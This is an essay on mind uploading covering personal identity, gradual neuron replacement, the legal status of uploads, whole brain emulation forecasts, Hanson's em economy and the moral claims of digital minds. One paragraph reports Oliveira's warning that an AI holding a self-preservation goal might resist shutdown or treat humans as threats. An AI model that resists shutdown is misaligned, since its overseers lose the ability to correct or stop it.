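As a child, Jonah Goldwater couldn't understand how his father's fax machine sent a piece of paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, uses the answer to argue that uploading works only if minds are abstract:

1. A fax machine sends information, and the machine at the other end uses it to mark a new sheet of paper. The original sheet doesn't go anywhere.
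2. Uploading works in the same way. It transmits information, which a computer uses to make another instance.
3. So uploading can transmit a mind only if the mind is the information, and not the brain that stores it.
4. Information is abstract, and one piece of information can have many instances, all equally genuine.

If Clara is like a novel, the woman and the upload are both Clara, and neither is a fake. Any copy of a novel is the novel, so it survives the burning of its manuscript as long as another copy exists. But if she is like a painting, the upload is a reproduction, because a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the photographs of it are.

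Goldwater argues that the leading theories of personal identity are incompatible with uploading because they treat a person as a particular thing, like the painting. This includes the memory theory, which seems to support uploading. He doesn't claim that minds are in fact abstract.

Treating Clara as information removes the contradiction, since one novel can be in two places. But if the woman then breaks her wrist and the upload learns Dutch, it is unclear whether Clara, who is supposed to be both of them, knows Dutch. Olson objects that a pattern can't change. When someone moves chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs change their arrangement, but the square pattern doesn't become round. People do change, if only by waking up and falling asleep, so a person can't be a pattern. At most a person is one instance of a pattern, and that doesn't explain how the instance could get into a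 computer.

Olson's own explanation is that uploading fails because people are material things. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, as living bodies do, but not all at once. Clara can't be sent to a computer for the same reason a dog can't be sent by telegraph. If she is an animal or a brain, that animal or brain stays in the scanner, intact or destroyed, and only a description of it reaches the computer.

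This argument is strong if the same rules apply to persons as to dogs. Some philosophers think they don't. They hold that a body makes up a person as clay makes up a statue, and that a computer could later make up the person instead. Olson replies that this view doesn't explain how a person could survive losing all her matter, but only asserts that she could.

Olson takes a different defence more seriously, the theory that things have parts in time as well as in space. Two railway lines can share a stretch of track and then separate. In the same way, if the technician makes two uploads, two people shared Clara's life up to the scan and live separately after it, so no one thing ever becomes two. Olson grants that on this theory something conscious could pass from a body to a computer. He thinks that whether it counts as one person throughout depends on whether the upload has what matters to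 the person before the scan, and for that he relies on the kidnapping case. His argument against this defence therefore rests on an intuition that he doubts.

### Replacing one neuron at a time

In another version, surgeons replace Clara's neurons with artificial ones a few at a time while she keeps living at home. To finish in ten years, they would have to replace about 270 neurons a second. Only one person ever claims the house, and there is no moment when one person stops and another wakes up. This seems much safer than the destructive scan.

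Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy stand or fall together. One way to argue for this is to change the gradual version in small steps:

1. Suppose Clara survives replacement over ten years.
2. Make it faster. The surgeons take a year, then a day, then a second. Each artificial neuron does the same job as before, so it's hard to see why any particular speed would kill her.
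3. Make the batches bigger. The surgeons replace a thousand neurons at once, then half the brain, then all of it.
4. Move the replacements. They sit in a computer across town, with radio links to whatever remains of the brain. Distance alone shouldn't matter if the signals arrive on time.
5. Now all of Clara's neurons stop together, and a computer elsewhere carries on from the state they were in. That is a destructive scan-and-copy.

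If every change is harmless, Clara survives the destructive scan too. But anyone who is sure that the scan kills her should conclude, by the same argument, that gradual replacement kills her slowly.

A chain of small steps is not a proof, though. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but taking enough of them does. Someone who trusts only the gradual method needs to find a step that makes a difference, and Olson's rule about matter suggests one. With two batches, half of Clara's old brain works alongside the first replacements, whereas with one batch, nothing old ever works alongside anything new. That difference is real, but relying on it makes her survival depend on the number of batches, even if the finished emulation is the same.

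Olson doubts that anyone believes gradual uploading is possible but all-at-once uploading isn't. He accepts that the gradual method largely avoids the branching and duplication problems. But branching comes back if the surgeons keep the old neurons alive and put them back together. This is a version of Thomas Hobbes's puzzle about a ship whose old planks someone saves and reassembles. The rebuilt brain has all of Clara's original matter, the artificial one has the unbroken history, and both remember the wedding.

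Gradual replacement also has a practical difficulty, because if the artificial neurons are inside Clara's skull, she has a new brain in an ageing body. On the view that she is an animal, she might well survive this, like a patient given an artificial heart. But to get her into a data centre, someone must either carry the hardware there or copy its state, and copying its state is scan-and-copy again. Goldwater thinks the phrase "gradual uploading" involves a mistake similar to calling a fax machine a teleporter, since replacing a part in place doesn't transmit anybody.

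### Who gets the house?

A court would have to decide long before philosophers agreed. After the harmless scan, it could reasonably leave the house with the woman, since she never moved out. Suppose Clara had signed an agreement before the scan that the upload would get nothing. If the upload objected that it never signed, it would be admitting that it isn't Clara, and it would lose its claim to the house anyway. It would still need somewhere to run and some protection from being switched off. The marriage is different, because a court can't decide whom the husband loves.

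Compromise is harder when the scan destroys Clara's brain. If Clara is dead, her will takes effect and her husband may remarry. If the upload is Clara, it keeps the house and he would commit bigamy by remarrying. The court could know everything about the scan and the upload and still not know whether the upload is Clara.

Legal personhood may matter more to the upload than identity. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) discuss the television series *Upload*, in which a company called Horizen runs uploads of the dead. Living relatives pay for the subscription, and if they cancel it, the upload can disappear. An upload that can't own property or make contracts could be in the same position, even if philosophers agreed that it was Clara.

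Someone also has to control the scan file. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* asks whether our relation to a replica gives us special rights over its creation and over the psychological data that someone could use to make it. For Clara, such a right would need to cover every use of the file. Software is quick and easy to copy exactly, as *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out, so permission to make one upload could otherwise become permission to make thousands.

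Oliveira worries about the same features of digital minds in his 2025 blog post about AI, which draws heavily on a *Science* article by Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino. He argues that rights, contracts and social norms assume that people are mortal, fragile and roughly equal. A digital mind might be none of these, since it could be copied endlessly or be far more intelligent than any human. If such minds could also merge, the idea of an individual might break down.

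The points about copying and death largely apply to uploads too, though an upload with a backup is less vulnerable to accidents than the original Clara. The point about superior intelligence applies less well, because the upload would start with Clara's abilities. Merging would probably be harder for uploads than for some designed AIs. After two copies of Clara had lived apart for a year, their synapses would have changed in different ways, and there's no obvious way to combine them into one working brain.

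Oliveira also warns that people who believe AI is conscious might attribute to it a goal of self-preservation. He thinks this could be dangerous because a machine with that goal might resist shutdown or come to see humans as threats. Following Bengio and Elmoznino, he notes that we could choose to build AI that is more like a tool. We would not have that choice with a faithful upload. If Clara feared death, her upload would fear deletion, and engineers could remove the fear only by changing the mind they had promised to preserve.

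## How does his view compare with those of Sandberg, Bostrom and Hanson?

Neither Bellantoni's review nor the publisher's description of *The Digital Mind* mentions Anders Sandberg, Nick Bostrom or Robin Hanson, so comparing Oliveira's view with theirs means comparing separate arguments. Sandberg, who trained in computational neuroscience, and Bostrom, a philosopher, worked together at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In May 2007 the institute held a two-day workshop on how to emulate a brain, which Hanson attended.

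### The 2008 roadmap

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom turned the workshop's discussions into a roadmap, which they call a first draft. They distinguish an emulation that behaves like a generic human brain from one that behaves like a particular person's brain, with most of that person's memories and skills. They leave aside three further possible achievements as poorly understood and hard to test: doing the person's job, having conscious experiences, and actually being that person.

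They then list eleven levels of detail at which a computer could model a brain. For most levels, they estimate the computing power needed to run a model of a human brain in real time, and give a range for the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. The first year in each range assumes that the processing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years, and the second assumes that this takes 6.4 years.

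| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, as in classic AI programs | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons firing | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages inside neurons | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
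| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate | No estimate |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two hoped a coarser level would be enough, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9.

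A budget of $1 billion brings the dates forward by 11 to 19 years, which puts level 5 between 2022 and 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough.

The slower trend has turned out to be the better guide. For $1 billion, it gives about 2023 for level 4. Frontier, the first supercomputer officially to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second, did so in 2022 and cost roughly $600 million. The faster trend implied that $1 million would buy the same power by 2019. (The inputs listed for level 4 seem to multiply to 10¹⁹ if every connection needs updating, but by Sandberg and Bostrom's reckoning a factor of ten adds only about five years.)

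In 2017, Oliveira predicted that adequate computing power might be several decades away. On the roadmap's slower trend, it was then 25 years away for level 4 emulation and 51 years away for level 5. His view of computing power is therefore broadly consistent with the roadmap's, but he differs from it on how much people need to understand about the brain.

### Can engineers copy a brain they don't understand?

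Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing why a piece of the brain is organised as it is from knowing how it is organised and how it responds to signals. They argue that emulation mostly needs the second kind of knowledge, in the form of a database of the brain's parts and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Suppose that groups of neurons have to oscillate together for someone to see a red ball as one object. A correct model of the neurons will produce the oscillation whether or not its programmers know what it is for.

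This conflicts with Oliveira's worry that the brain is poorly understood. Bellantoni asks in a review how anyone could build an emulator "when so much of how we think is still opaque to us". Sandberg and Bostrom would reply that nobody has to know how we think. They expected the most likely causes of delay to be limited computing power and a lack of money for scanning facilities.

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that researchers need some idea of what the brain's systems do, both to know which data to collect and to test the result. They also concede that the approach depends on what they call scale separation, meaning that events at a small scale can be summarised without tracking each one. Computers have this property, since software can imitate an old machine's logic without modelling every electric current, but turbulent water doesn't, because small swirls keep affecting large ones. They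 accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains, like turbulent water, lack scale separation at every level.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a trade-off between insight and technology. Engineers with superb scanners and enormous computers could copy a brain's chemistry with almost no understanding of how the brain works. With worse equipment, they would need theory to tell them which details they could safely leave out. Oliveira's obstacles are therefore linked, because more computing power would reduce the understanding required, though only if someone could also measure the extra detail.

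Attempts to emulate the roundworm give each side some support. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. There is still no faithful emulation of the worm, and computing power isn't the reason, so they misjudged what would cause the delay. But much of what modellers lack is information about the worm's parts, which their roadmap always required. The failure to emulate the worm is therefore weak evidence that emulation needs a theory of how worms make decisions.

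A blind test on a fly or a young zebrafish would be much better evidence. One team would build a model from only the animal's wiring and measurements of individual cells, then fix every setting. A second team would record living animals in situations the first team had never seen. If the model's activity matched the recordings, copying a brain without a theory of how the whole works would have succeeded. If it matched only after the modellers adjusted each circuit to suit a theory of what the circuit was for, Oliveira's worry would look right.

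Sandberg and Bostrom usefully add the suggestion of modeling the same small brain at several levels of detail and looking for the level beyond which more detail makes no difference. They also propose growing an artificial network in software, cutting it into virtual slices, and checking whether a tracing program recovers the true wiring. This second test would check the mapping but not the theory of how neurons work.

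### AI or emulation first?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes emulation as one of several routes to an intellect that greatly exceeds any human's. The others are AI, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks of people. An emulation would begin with only human abilities, but faster hardware could speed it up. Bostrom calculates that an emulation running a million times faster than a brain could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

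Bostrom's requirements for emulation are the usual three: scanning, modelling and computing power. He thought AI more likely to get there first, for three main reasons:

- Emulation needs all three technologies to mature, and people would probably see animal emulations coming years in advance. AI might be missing only a few ideas, and someone could have them at any time.
- Emulation depends on equipment that was clearly inadequate in 2014, so it was very unlikely to arrive soon.
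- Partial knowledge of the brain could help AI designers before anyone had a complete emulation. Bostrom worried about this possibility, because a machine with a few borrowed brain mechanisms might be neither well understood nor human in its motives.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes the opposite order. He asked AI researchers how far their specialities had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. He also says in *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* that designing AI "may take centuries", whereas emulation needs only three technologies to become good enough.

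Oliveira doesn't seem to favour one route to digital minds. His Singularity University speaker profile, *Arlindo Oliveira*, places them in the "distant future", "either by direct emulation or by some other approach". He was also more cautious than Bostrom about superintelligence. *Inteligência Artificial*, a collection edited by Domingos, Martins and colleagues from a 2019 lecture series in Lisbon, includes his essay on general AI. In their introduction, the editors say he sees a long and uncertain road ahead and thinks superintelligence may never arrive.

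By late 2026, Bostrom's order looks right. Designed systems write software, prove theorems and complete tasks that would take a skilled person days, while no one has yet emulated a worm. Hanson's calculation went wrong because it assumed AI would progress at a steady pace, but progress sped up enormously. Bostrom's reasons have held up less well than his conclusion. New ideas mattered, but much of the progress came from training bigger networks on more data, and very little from brain scans.

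In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. When they polled conference attendees in 2011, the median estimates were a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Bostrom now writes on his website that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off".

Forecasts of emulation have a poor record too. In *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn recalls the neuroscientist Henry Markram saying in 2009 that simulating an entire human brain would be possible within ten years. Cogburn also cites another neuroscientist, Dobromir Rahnev, who thinks uploading is very likely possible but perhaps 200 years away.

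If AI arrives first, it could speed up emulation, since AI already does most of the tracing in brain maps. But it would weaken the commercial reason for emulating people, because an employer who can already rent a capable machine has little need for an emulated accountant. People would still have scientific and personal reasons to emulate brains.

### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson expects emulations of human brains, which he calls ems, to come before human-level AI. His most important prediction is that wages would then fall close to the cost of running an em. The LessWrong entry *Whole Brain Emulation* summarises his argument that ems would be copied until a copy's labour was worth only what it costs to run.

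Suppose a country has a million accountants who each earn $50 an hour, and the wage falls by a fifth every time the number of accountants doubles. Running an em accountant costs $2 an hour, and making another copy costs almost nothing.

1. A firm starts the first em accountant and makes $48 an hour from it.
2. Other firms do the same. When the number of accountants has doubled, the wage is $40. After another doubling it is $32.
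3. Making one more copy is profitable while the wage is above $2, so firms keep copying. The wage reaches $2 after about 14.4 doublings, when there are 22 billion accountants.
4. Copying stops. Total pay has risen from $50 million an hour to about $44 billion, but no human can live on $2 an hour.

In practice, ems would spread across every kind of job, so there would not be 22 billion accountants. The one-fifth fall in wages with each doubling is also an invented figure. If wages fell faster, there would be fewer copies, but the wage would still end up near $2. Total pay is less certain, and would shrink if each doubling cut the wage by more than half.

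The $2 is for an hour as the em experiences it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, and that this probably holds up to at least a million times faster or slower than a human. An em running a thousand times faster than a human could therefore do a 2,000-hour work year in two hours, for $4,000. An em that retired and ran at a thousandth of human speed would cost about $18 a year.

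Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so. Humans would lose their jobs, but those who owned land or shares could become rich. Those who owned nothing would depend on insurance, relatives or charity.

Critics have attacked both the forecast and the world it describes. Socrates (2016), the pseudonymous host of a podcast on which Hanson appeared, calls the book an "efficiency utopia" in which ems "live to work". Hanson replies that he is forecasting this world rather than recommending it, and that it needn't be miserable. He argues that most humans in history lived near subsistence and still valued their lives, that ems wouldn't go hungry or fall ill, and that employers would choose to copy people who enjoyed working. But selecting people who work hard at $2 an hour might favour those who can't say no as well as those who enjoy the work.

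Others doubt that many people would agree to this life. Hanson replies that a few would be enough to make the wage fall, even if everyone else refused. He expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand humans.

Governments could restrict copying or set a minimum wage for ems. Hanson thinks a restriction on copying would have to cover nearly the whole world, because any city that allowed unlimited copying would soon outgrow the rest. That is plausible if the city's economy doubles every month, though governments might well act before then. An em can't move to a permissive city unless someone there has a copy of its file, and many ems would guard their files carefully because, in Hanson's account, most fear mind theft, since a thief could enslave or torture the copy.

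Copying also makes death an everyday question in Hanson's world. An em might make a copy of itself for one afternoon's task and end the copy when the task is done. Hanson expects ems to see this as something like forgetting an evening, but whether the copy should see it that way depends on the theories of identity that divided Clara from her upload.

Much of Hanson's economic argument also applies to designed AI, because it depends on cheap copying rather than on brains. If a designed system can do an accountant's work for $2 an hour, competition will push the price of that work towards $2, whether or not anyone has scanned an accountant's brain. Most of the book's detail about how ems would live doesn't carry over, since he derives it from human psychology and designed systems needn't want leisure or fear theft.

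### What would digital minds deserve?

If digital workers do have experiences, an economy of cheap copies also creates a moral problem. Oliveira raises the question of rights for digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom go further, arguing that some digital minds could have stronger moral claims than humans do, even on ordinary views about whose welfare counts.

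One reason is cost. Suppose it costs $40,000 to support a human for a year. At $2 an hour, the same money would buy about 2.3 years of an em's experience, or 228 years if hardware became a hundred times cheaper. Anyone who wanted to create as much good life as possible with a fixed budget would then spend it on ems. Designers might also create minds whose pleasures were far more intense than any human's. A faithful upload wouldn't have this advantage, because it would begin with human feelings.

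Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99 percent and humans the rest. They don't conclude that humans should give everything away. In a future vastly richer than the present, 0.01 percent could still make every human very wealthy, and digital minds would give up almost nothing. The compromise looks attractive, but it works only if someone can enforce it and people can tell which machines have any welfare.

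### Work before digital minds

Oliveira's published remarks about society mostly concern changes that don't require digital minds. According to Singularity University's profile of him, AI may replace a significant fraction of workers in many jobs in the near future, long before emulation. Técnico Lisboa's list of his media appearances includes 2017 interviews headlined "The technological revolutions may destroy 50% of the jobs" and "Let the robots pay taxes!" In *Will AI Systems Mostly Amplify or Erode Human Capacities?*, Oliveira (2026) warns of over-reliance on AI, loss of skills, surveillance and new kinds of inequality. He wants schools to teach reasoning and judgement, and people to question what AI tells them, but he doesn't want to slow innovation.

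Hanson derives a wage from one assumption, so his prediction could be tested against events fairly precisely. Oliveira names risks and remedies without predicting how large either will be, which makes his view harder to refute but less useful for planning. His remedies also suit a world in which human judgement is still worth paying for, whereas in Hanson's world even a better-educated human accountant can't compete with an emulated one that costs $2 an hour.

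A robot tax would work much better in Hanson's world. In the accountancy example, a 1 percent tax on the ems' pay would raise about $440 million an hour, nearly nine times what the human accountants used to earn. That would easily support the accountants, unless the ems had all moved to a country without the tax.

| | Oliveira | Sandberg and Bostrom | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | No principle of physics or biology rules it out | Feasible if the brain has scale separation | Assumes it and works out the results |
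| Timing | Several decades for computing power; digital minds in the distant future | Before mid-century if level 5 is enough; Bostrom expected AI first | Within about a century, before human-level AI |
| Main obstacle | Possibly poor understanding of the brain | Computing power and money for scanning | Getting all three technologies good enough |
| Identity | Discusses copies; no reported verdict | Left aside in the roadmap | Expects ems to get used to being copied |
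| Social effects | Job losses, inequality, questions about rights | Immense economic impact; for Bostrom, moral claims that may exceed ours | Wages near running cost and very fast growth |
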